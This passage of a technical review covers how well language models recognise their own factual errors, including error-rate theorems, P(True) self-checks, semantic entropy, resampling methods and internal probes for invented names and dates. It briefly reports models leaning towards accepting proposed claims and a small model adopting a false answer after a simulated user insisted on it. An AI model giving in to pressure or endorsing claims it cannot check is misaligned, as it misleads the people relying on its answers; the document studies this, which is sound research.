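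Some models also tend towards agreeing. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true proposals but rejected only 64% of false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was balanced, at 82% and 83%, while the smaller Flash Lite accepted 78% and rejected 56%. Every model always gave a verdict, including those that often declined to state a lottery number. In one published reply about a 2002 draw, the model writes that it has no database to consult, then accepts the numbers on the grounds that statements in prompts like this one are often accurate.

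More reasoning can strengthen the tendency to accept proposals. When GPT 5.4 Mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, it accepted 91% of true proposals instead of 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones instead of 54%. The sum of the two rates rose slightly, so its verdicts were a little more informative overall. The share of facts it could state barely changed.

This last result seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who found that reasoning recovers about half of the facts that strong models have stored but can't recall directly. But they compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, and low reasoning effort may already bring most of the benefit. The kind of fact also matters. Generating related facts can help a model recall a band's first concert, but the closing price on a particular day has few useful associations.

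Multiple-choice tests make recognition look better than it would be when a model checks a finished answer. Calderon and colleagues asked about facts in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the order was reversed. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13. But a model can get a multiple-choice question right with only a slight preference for the correct answer over the others. Someone checking a biography shows the model only the claim it wrote, with no alternatives to compare. Gemma 2, for instance, would have endorsed both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as the maker of the Volvo B58.

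The researchers also supplied the false proposals about prices and scores, and in the test with medical images, models accepted their own errors more readily than those of others. GPT 5.4's 88% for basketball scores is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how many of its own errors it would catch.

### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove a connection between recognising valid statements and writing them. Their theorem uses a classification task called "Is It Valid", in which a classifier must tell valid texts from errors. Half of the examples are valid texts, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible ones.

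Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of possible errors. The classifier calls a text valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. It is small if the model is calibrated in this limited sense, as models usually are after their first stage of training.

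The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in the model's output. If an error is above the threshold, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so such errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as of all possible errors. If valid texts are below the threshold, a calibrated model must place about as much probability there as the training data do. The valid texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on errors. Each kind of mistake affects only half of the examples in the classification task, so the model's error rate is about twice the misclassification rate.

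A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The classifier's threshold is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates. Every date falls just below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, and its misclassification rate is 50%. With one valid date and a δ of zero, the theorem puts the model's error rate at 99.7% or more. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

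If we ignore the theorem's two small terms and write accuracies instead of error rates, it becomes v ≥ (1 + g)/2, where v is now the accuracy of this classifier. This is the same boundary as for a model that guesses on every fact it can't state, so the factor of two doesn't mean that writing facts is twice as hard as judging them. The theorem allows a larger gap but doesn't prove that there is one.

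The theorem also doesn't determine how the model answers when asked about a claim, because the classifier uses the model's probabilities for writing a text, not its answers to questions. In the birthday example, the classifier rejects every false date the model could write, but the model itself might reject them all or confirm each one when asked. Its Self-Unknown score could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the theorem would still hold. A high misclassification rate therefore predicts many errors, but not that the model will confirm them when asked.

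A second theorem explains why facts that appear once in the training data matter. It covers facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Let N be the number of training examples and s the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The opening section's rule of thumb, that 20% of birthdays appearing once means at least 20% wrong answers, holds for very large N. For a calibrated model, the formula gives at least 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with one million.

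The share of birthdays that the model has seen only once estimates how often someone will ask about a birthday it has never seen. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If many species in a sample of butterflies turn up only once, the sample probably missed many more. Kalai and colleagues also show that a learner can nearly reach the lower limit, so a good model could remember every birthday in its training data, including those it saw once, and still be wrong about the rest. These errors belong to the first regime, where the model has nothing to recognise.

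In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a narrower version of the result that didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Both versions allow a program to make no errors if it answers only from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know", but its δ is then large. Later training can move a model towards this behaviour, so the theorems don't make hallucination inevitable in the models people use.

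### Right answers that the model doesn't write

A different kind of error occurs when a model has information about the right answer but writes a wrong one. To test how deeply such knowledge can be hidden, Gekhman and colleagues had their three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer each question 1,000 times. The correct answer was always a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and used the probe to rank all the candidates.

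On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. These were about one in six of the questions that the model got wrong on every attempt. On the other five in six, the probe did not rank the right answer first, and the model may not have known the fact.

Hidden knowledge is hard to use if the model never generates the right answer. When the researchers picked the answer the probe scored highest from the 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also added the right answer to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

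The amount of hidden knowledge varied a lot. In relative terms, the probe beat the best outward measure by 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The advantage was small for Llama because asking the model whether an answer was correct already worked fairly well. In every setting, asking this ranked answers better than the model's probability of writing them did. This generation-verification gap can be observed without access to the model's internals. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, so part of its lead could come from learning the task.

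Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for rare facts in OLMo 2. Their probe reached 84%, while the model's own answers reached 54%. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so the difference between them doesn't measure the share of facts that the model encodes but fails to state.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and chooses the next token only after the last layer. To find where the right answer gets lost, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for its first token in the middle layers of 13 open models. They called that token readable if it scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities.

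In the eight main models, the simplest of three reading methods found the right token in 23% to 42% of the cases where the model then chose another. Some of these hits are luck, since the right token would come first one time in nine by chance, and a control probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15% of cases. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. So the right answer is sometimes readable inside the model before it chooses a wrong one, but how often depends on the reading method.

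The researchers then raised the right token's support in the final layer to the level typical of the model's correct answers. In the eight main models, this made the right token win in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. In five Qwen3 models, it worked in 47% to 85%. (The figures come from a corrected version of the paper. An earlier one had processed the final layer's output twice and drew a false distinction between model families.)

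These high rates are weak evidence of the model's knowledge, because the edit uses the right answer and raising any token far enough will make the model output it. The edit even worked somewhat less often when the token had been readable than when it hadn't. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right afterwards, since a model forced to begin with "William" can still continue with "Shakespeare" when the author is William Golding.

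A smaller experiment gives better evidence of slips. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one layout and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". They copied the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The model then produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. A trivial change in layout therefore determined whether the model used information it already had. However, the experiment had only 18 to 45 such pairs per model.

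The model's average preferences also tended to be stronger for more frequent tokens, and they already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. But removing the part of the calculation linked to frequency corrected at most 5% of the failures, so a model seldom gets a birthplace wrong merely because the wrong city has a more common name.

### From short answers to long ones

All of these experiments test one fact at a time. To apply their results to a biography, we have to assume that a model stores and retrieves facts in much the same way when it writes a long text.

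Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested part of this assumption by also asking their 16 models the 3,000 questions from the five-fact prompts one at a time. The two answers were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases. If the results were independent, a model with 40% accuracy would show only 52% agreement, so short answers predict long ones to some extent. In most mismatches, the model got the fact right when asked about it alone and wrong in the longer answer.

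The real agreement is probably higher, because the automatic judge matched human labels on only 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones. If its mistakes were independent, they would make about 12% of consistent pairs look inconsistent. Correcting for this leaves real mismatches in roughly 13% to 19% of cases. These mismatches are good candidates for errors that a model would reject if asked, but the researchers didn't ask the models to judge the claims.

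Other differences between short tests and biographies are harder to correct for. The researcher chooses the facts in a short test, while a model writing a biography can leave out facts it has low confidence in or add filler that no short question covers. The short tests also use facts with a single right answer, and many claims in a biography are vaguer.

We could test the three regimes on long answers by sorting the claims in a set of biographies according to how often each fact appears in a public training text like OLMo 2's. If the regimes apply there, the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores should add up to about 100% for the rarest facts and to clearly more for those with moderate coverage. If the sum were the same for both, the gap found with short questions would poorly explain the errors that models recognise in their own long answers.

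## Can a model's knowledge be measured by questioning or resampling it?

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can partly measure its knowledge by asking it whether a claim is right, or by having it answer again and checking whether the claim reappears. Asking works fairly well on short trivia questions but poorly on long answers. Resampling has done better on biographies, but it takes far more computation, and neither method reliably catches an error that the model makes every time.

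### The probability of "True"

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with a questioning method that later work followed. They had a model answer a question on trivia, arithmetic or programming, then showed it the question and its answer in a separate prompt and asked whether the answer was true or false. They recorded P(True), the probability the model gave to "True" as the next token.

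The probability of an answer is harder to interpret than the probability of "True" or "False", because it is split among different ways of phrasing the answer, while "True" and "False" have few alternatives. A model that is certain about the first US president still divides its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and larger models judged their answers more accurately. But the models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. Example judgements in the prompt improved calibration more than discrimination. Discrimination improved when the prompt also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. This method combines questioning with resampling, since a list of five different birthplaces shows that the model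 is unsure.

To get a confidence from a current open model, someone reads the raw scores that the model computes for every token before it picks one. Phalod combines the scores of spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE" and then computes

confidence = σ(ℓ_T − ℓ_F), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here ℓ_T is the combined score of "True" and ℓ_F is the combined score of "False". If they are 2.0 and 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the confidence is 0.80. Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5.

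The formula leaves out every other token. If a model gives "True" a probability of 4% and "False" 1%, the confidence is also 0.80, although the model would almost certainly have written something else, such as "It depends".

### Does a second question beat the answer's own probability?

The second prompt requires extra computation, while the probability of the answer is already available. Phalod therefore compared P(True) with two measures of the answer's likelihood, the average and the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The table gives the AUC of each for the five small models on the multiple-choice science and misconception questions.

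| Model | Science: P(True) | Science: average | Science: sum | Misconceptions: P(True) | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |
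| TinyLlama | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |

On the science questions, P(True) was clearly best for three of the five models. The other two got only 28% of those questions right, so they had little knowledge to judge with. On the misconceptions, the sum beat P(True) for all five. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the sum's AUC is calculated on the answers selected by the sum, while the AUCs in the other two columns are calculated on the answers with the best average.

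A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in practice. If Phi-2 answers only the half of the science questions it is most confident about, it gets 26.8% of them wrong using P(True) and 25.3% using the sum, even though P(True) has the higher AUC. Asking the second question does help with Qwen-7B. Someone who tolerates a 10% error rate could keep 46% of its science answers using P(True), 33% using the sum and less than 1% using the average.

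Token probabilities are less useful in long text because they mix doubt about a fact with doubt about how to phrase it. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, three measures based on them averaged AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies. Asking the model a second question, to judge what it wrote, also works less well on long answers than on short ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, the same two Llama models had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 when they judged their trivia answers and 0.58 to 0.68 when they judged their long answers.

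### What else the model can see

A verdict also depends on the rest of the prompt. Adding "None of the above" made ChatGPT stop endorsing many true claims. Phalod found that asking the model to audit the answer, instead of asking whether it was correct, changed the AUC by at most 0.026 on the science questions but by up to 0.072 on the misconceptions, where the verdicts were already unreliable.

The text before the question can matter much more. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer until the model adopted it. The researchers saved that conversation, edited it in different ways and asked the original question again. With the whole conversation in its context, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases. With only the original question and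 a neutral reply before the final request, it was right in 42.

The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it still had the facts but often didn't state them. The effect was not statistically clear in the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Dutta and colleagues tested. A wrong answer didn't always mean a model still endorsed the falsehood. In an earlier run where several models could see the full conversation, 68 of 126 answers were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 hedged or declined, and two gave some other answer.

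A model's own draft influences it less than an insistent user does, but the draft may still contain the error, which is a good reason to ask about each claim in a new conversation. However, a claim can be hard to judge on its own. For example, a chatbot's answer about Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, included the statement that a fall from 800 to 600 "may be considered normal". Qwen1.5 7B accepted this statement when shown it alone. It rejected the statement when the prompt also included its own earlier output, written while checking previous statements, that levels should be between 10 and 125 nanomoles per litre.

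The example comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-form Hallucination Detection with Self-elicitation*. Their method, SelfElicit, goes through an answer one statement at a time:

1. The model chooses "True", "False" or "Not sure" and explains its choice. The probability of "False" is the statement's hallucination score.
2. The program stores each sentence of the explanation under the names and terms it mentions.
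3. Before the next statement, it retrieves stored sentences about the same names and terms and adds them to the prompt.
4. If a new sentence contradicts a stored one, the model chooses which of the two to keep.

The fourth step is needed because explanations can also be wrong. In one case, the model wrongly denied that Dermovate and Daivonex, two brand-name medicines, are used for psoriasis. A stored sentence contradicted this denial, and the model chose the stored sentence when it had to pick between them.

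To find out what the explanations add, Liu and colleagues compared SelfElicit with asking about each statement alone and with adding only the earlier statements from the text. These are some of the AUCs for detecting sentences that contain an error.

| Texts | Model | Statement alone | With earlier statements | SelfElicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from FActScore | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.524 |
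| Biographies from WikiBio | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.527 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Medical answers | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.803 |
| Medical answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.773 |
| Medical answers | GPT-4o mini | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.682 |

Adding the earlier statements raised the AUC in six of the 13 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in seven. SelfElicit beat the isolated question in all 13. So the surrounding text alone is about as likely to hurt as to help, while the facts the model brings up as it explains its verdicts are useful.

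Even so, the FActScore results are close to chance. The medical results are better, but only 4.4% of the medical sentences contained an error, so flagging errors still produces many false alarms. Llama had an AUC of 0.773 but an F1 score of just 0.21. The models also checked texts from existing collections instead of their own writing, so the figures measure how well they recognise errors in general rather than how much they know about their own errors.

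### Confidence in words and predictions before answering

If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, a user can still ask the model how confident it is. The model can reply with a number or hedge with phrases such as "it is likely that". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this and finds that models are usually overconfident, although the results vary by task. It also reports that stated confidence often fails to match the model's own uncertainty, which is a separate problem from overconfidence.

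Suppose a model names Leeds as someone's birthplace in nine out of ten attempts and states 90% confidence. That confidence is faithful because it matches the model's behavior. If only half of the birthplaces it gives with 90% confidence are right, the model is also badly calibrated. According to the survey, leading models mostly fail at faithfulness too. Telling them in a system prompt that they are good at assessing themselves consistently improved their faithfulness. Long reasoning can make confidence less informative even as it makes answers more accurate.

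A model can also predict, before answering a question, whether its answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and trained an additional output to estimate it. The target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. The estimate went up when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, as it should. On new kinds of tasks, the estimate still helped identify which questions the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated.

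Such a predictor may learn only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own performance somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so some of what the predictor learns is specific to the model.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of the training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the models stated their confidence in words before training but gave it through a probe afterwards.

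But accuracy is easy to confuse with consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option over the rest. Yax and colleagues measure consistency with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

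After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predictions on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated itself on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency.

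Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn to detect how settled their own answer is, which works on any topic, and also learn how well they tend to do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. Only the second ability can expose an error that a model makes consistently, and it works only on questions similar to those in training. All the questions were multiple-choice, so it is unclear how far this applies to free text. If it does, a trained model's confidence estimate for a claim about an unfamiliar person mostly indicates whether the model would make the same claim again, which resampling measures directly and without training.

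### Comparing several versions of an answer

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, is based on the idea that a model with knowledge of a subject will give similar accounts of it each time. The model writes several more versions of a passage, choosing tokens with some randomness. In one variant, the model then checks whether each new version supports each sentence of the original. Sentences with little support are probably made up. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to smaller units by breaking the text into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure) and scoring each one.

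*Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 67% for SelfCheckGPT on factual content. Chance level on this measure is the share of the content that is factual, so it varies between datasets, unlike the chance level of an AUC. About 24% of the sentences were factual in the part of the WikiBio collection that Liu and colleagues used for testing. If the original test had a similar share, 67% is far better than chance.

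### Semantic entropy

Comparing whole passages has a weakness, which is that a second biography may leave out a fact simply because it covers other things. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues avoided this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* by asking about each fact separately. Their procedure for biographies has four steps:

1. Extract the claims from the biography.
2. Write questions that each claim would answer. For "She studied at Yale", one question is where she studied.
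3. Have the model answer each question several times, with the biography up to that claim in the prompt.
4. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Yale" and "Yale University" count as the same answer, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

The result is the semantic entropy. It uses the formula for H above, with pᵢ as the share of answers in group i. Suppose six of ten answers name Yale, three name Juilliard and one names New York University. Then

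H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and a high value indicates a confabulation. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

Entropy measures doubt about the question as a whole, so in this example it is 0.90 whether the biography named Yale, which six answers support, or New York University, which only one supports. Judging the biography's claim also requires checking which group of answers it belongs to.

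A model that gives the same false answer each time it is resampled looks certain. If the woman studied at Juilliard but all ten answers name Yale, the entropy is 0. False beliefs produce this pattern, and so do many errors that models make with high certainty.

True claims can look doubtful for the opposite reason. Suppose a model is asked ten times which award an actress has won, and she has won three. If four answers name one award and three name each of the others, the entropy is 1.09, higher than in the Yale example, although all ten answers are correct. Entropy also rises if the grouping step treats "actor" and "film star" as different professions. Questions with a single short answer, such as a birth year, avoid most of this problem.

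### Cross-examining several biographies

A false premise can also make several complete biographies agree. When Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, who designs racing cars, three described him as an Irish architect. In one of these, the model invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards for him, and all 11 claims were false. The claim that he was an architect still scored 0.60, because three of the five biographies supported it.

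Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, combines this kind of support with separate questions. Asked for Byrne's profession outside the biography, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It then estimated how far each answer contradicted the claim, and the claim's faithfulness, which is 1 minus the average contradiction, came out at 0.17. Multiplying support by faithfulness would reduce the claim's score from 0.60 to 0.10. (The published formula multiplies support by a penalty for contradictions and calls the result uncertainty, which would make well-supported claims look more doubtful. This is presumably a misprint.)

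The model also produces the contradiction estimates, which can be strange. It rated the answer "He is an architect" as 50% contradictory to the claim that Byrne is an Irish architect. If it had rated the contradiction as zero, the faithfulness would have been 0.33.

Questions with several possible answers also cause the opposite error here, making an invented claim look faithful. The biography gave Byrne a President's Award of Excellence in Architecture, while the separate answers named two different gold medals. Since an architect can win several awards, the model rated the contradiction as low, and the invented claim got a faithfulness of 0.72, the highest of the 11. Only its low support of 0.20 suggested that it was false. Semantic entropy would treat the different awards as a sign of doubt, which is correct for Byrne, but it would do the same for someone who has really won several.

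Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people and 50 popular topics, with five answers for each. Support across the five answers had an average AUC of 0.833 on biographies and 0.723 on popular topics. Adding the questions raised these averages slightly, to 0.864 and 0.740, so most of the information came from resampling.

The method also applies part of the penalty for a contradicted claim to the claims after it, since they may build on a false premise. This raised the average AUC on biographies only from 0.849 to 0.856 for the four models in that comparison. Checking the answers against earlier claims worked better than checking them against later ones for all six models on biographies and for five of the six on popular topics. This fits the idea that a model invents details to match what it has already written, but the differences were small.

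GPT-4o had the lowest AUC on biographies, at 0.748, compared with 0.932 for Qwen2. One possible reason is that a stronger model's remaining errors are more consistent. Another is that a high AUC can come from distinguishing obscure people from famous ones, which is easier for a model that knows very little about the obscure ones.

This effect can be large. Suppose 90 of 100 claims about famous people are true, and 20 of 100 claims about obscure people are true. A score that is high for every claim about a famous person and low for every claim about an obscure one has an AUC of 0.85, although it doesn't separate true claims from false ones within any biography. If all the claims go into one calculation, an AUC of 0.86 is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Calculating the AUC within each biography and then averaging would remove the effect.

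Support across versions did very well, but SelfCheckGPT, which works in a similar way, did only about as well as chance on biographies in the self-elicitation tests. Its AUC on the FActScore biographies was 0.495 with Qwen1.5 and 0.536 with Llama 2. Those models were smaller, and they were checking text from an existing collection. New samples from a model show how sure that model is, but they contain less information about whether a different system was guessing when it wrote the text. Resampling should therefore work best with the model that wrote the answer.

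### The cost of checking every claim

In the experiments with GPT-4o, 235 biographies contained 4,759 claims, which led to 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers, or about 133 new answers per biography. Writing five biographies of one person took about 1,300 tokens, while the full check, including the rewriting, took about 254,000.

Fan and colleagues report that the check uses 47% more tokens than an earlier resampling method. But they include the tokens used to label claims with Wikipedia in both totals, and someone using the check in practice wouldn't need those labels. Without them, the check uses about 81% more tokens than the earlier method, and its AUC is two to three points higher on average.

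Self-elicitation takes less compute because it needs only one verdict and explanation per statement. Its search for contradictions could in principle grow with the square of the number of statements, but in a test on medical answers, the method needed this search in only 18% of cases, and the search used 2.8% of the tokens.

The full check by Fan and colleagues uses more than half of its tokens to compare each claim with the other versions of the biography. The number of tokens needed for this step grows faster than the length of the answer. A biography twice as long has about twice as many claims, and each is compared with text that is also twice as long, so the step uses up to four times as many tokens.

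## Can errors be read from a model's internal activity?

Many errors can be read from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on long answers find invented names and dates much better than questioning the model or resampling its answers did in the same tests, and running them takes almost no compute. It is less clear that they measure what a model knows about itself, because a probe built on one model works nearly as well on text another model wrote.

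### What a linear probe computes

When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, known as the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token at a chosen layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for P(True). If the total inside σ is 2, the probability that the token belongs to an error is 0.88. Training uses labelled tokens to adjust only w and b, and leaves the model unchanged. The model already computes the hidden states as it writes, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

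The classifier is deliberately simple because a large one that finds errors may have computed the answer itself. A weighted sum can only pick up information that the hidden state already holds in a fairly direct form.

### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* builds a probe for long answers in four steps.

1. Collect answers full of details. The prompts cover specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and ask for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.
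2. Label the entities. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picks out names, places, dates, quantities and citations and looks each one up. An entity counts as hallucinated if the search contradicts it or can't settle the matter.
3. Train the probe to score every token, using a layer about 95% of the way through the network.
4. Give each entity the highest score among its tokens.

The fourth step is needed because an error is often confined to a single token. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, and averaging over the whole phrase would weaken the signal.

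The researchers also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Long answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probe worked well on HealthBench, whose prompts were not in its training data, although that data did cover medicine. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, it caught 65% of the hallucinated ones without adapters and 72% with them, compared with 39% for semantic entropy.

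The comparison puts semantic entropy at some disadvantage. For long answers, the researchers had the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity, instead of asking it a question about the fact. The continuations can differ because they turn to other details, even if the model has high confidence in the fact.

The probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while semantic entropy used none. To check how much that mattered, the researchers trained the models on labelled examples to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination. This training barely improved the models' poor results. Training data alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's lead, although a different training method might have worked better.

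Adapters change the model's hidden states before the probe reads them, so the linear probe's figures are a better measure of what the original model encoded. Without a penalty for changing the model's output, adapters also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding the penalty prevented this damage and kept the AUC at 0.89.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

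A person who checked 50 of the entities agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 texts based on Wikipedia. The labelling procedure caught 729 of the errors (81%) but also rejected 15.8% of the entities it picked out from the unchanged parts.

Those rates could lead the procedure to label many true entities as hallucinated. Suppose a text has 100 entities, 20 of them false, and the procedure picks out every true one. It would then label about 16 false entities and 13 true ones as hallucinated, so about 44% of the entities with that label would be true.

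Random mistakes in the labels would only make the probe look worse than it is. But if Claude tends to reject facts with little coverage online, the probe could learn to detect obscurity and score higher by matching the wrong labels. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the AUC by about 0.01, so the probe hadn't just learned the biases of one labelling model. But Opus would also have trouble checking facts that are hard to find.

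The labels also cover only some of the errors a biography can contain. A sentence can be wrong without containing an invented name, for example if it links a real senator to a real treaty that the senator had nothing to do with. The procedure sometimes handles such errors by labelling a whole phrase, but it wasn't designed for them.

### Training on short answers isn't enough

Most probe research uses short questions because they are much easier to label. To test whether short questions are enough, the researchers trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either trivia questions or long answers, then tested them on the other kind of text. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC below long-answer probes on long answers, however many training examples they had.

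The choice of trivia questions may explain part of the difference. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. A probe trained on these questions gets no examples of facts that the model gets right only some of the time, and long answers contain many such facts. The selection also makes the trivia AUCs in the table higher than they would be on unfiltered questions.

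### Does the probe read self-knowledge?

Five models read one another's answers, each with a probe trained on its own answers. The probes' AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on the model's own. If the probes detected that a model was guessing, they should have worked clearly better on that model's own text.

When Llama reads an answer written by Mistral, its hidden states can't contain a trace of guessing the names, because Llama didn't choose them. They can contain Llama's knowledge of the subject, or patterns in the text that any reader could learn to notice. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and text from larger models was harder to judge. Both results are consistent with the probe drawing on the reading model's knowledge, although the larger models also had larger adapters.

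In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found much the same on trivia questions. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model, but the best detector for a given model's answers was usually the largest one available, Qwen3 32B.

Patterns in the text may explain more of the probes' success than researchers have assumed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in the usual setting, where the model writes the answers itself. The paper also tests probes on proposed answers whose text gives no clue to whether they are right. Each answer states where an ant ends up after walking across a grid. On short walks, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On walks too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and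 0.54. So a model can hold information that its output doesn't show, as the Volvo example also suggested, but the amount of this information was modest and depended on the model being able to work out part of the answer.

Nobody has published this text-only comparison for the long-answer probes described above. However, the probes performed about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that they were just rating dates as riskier than places.

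A stricter test is whether a model's hidden states predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Masked by Consensus*. Their probes used only hidden states from the question, before any answer, to predict whether a particular model would get it right. On factual questions, another model's hidden states worked just as well for two of the three models.

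But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Llama knows the answer will usually be right about Gemma as well. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that only one of two models got right. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in every factual test, and the advantage grew toward the later layers. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

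This is good evidence that some of the signal is specific to the individual model. The size of that part is harder to interpret, because the way the questions were selected puts the other model at a disadvantage. On those questions, any sign that the other model knows the answer suggests the wrong answer about whether the first model does. For ordinary use, the result on all questions matters more, and there the model-specific part added little.

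### Familiar and unfamiliar names

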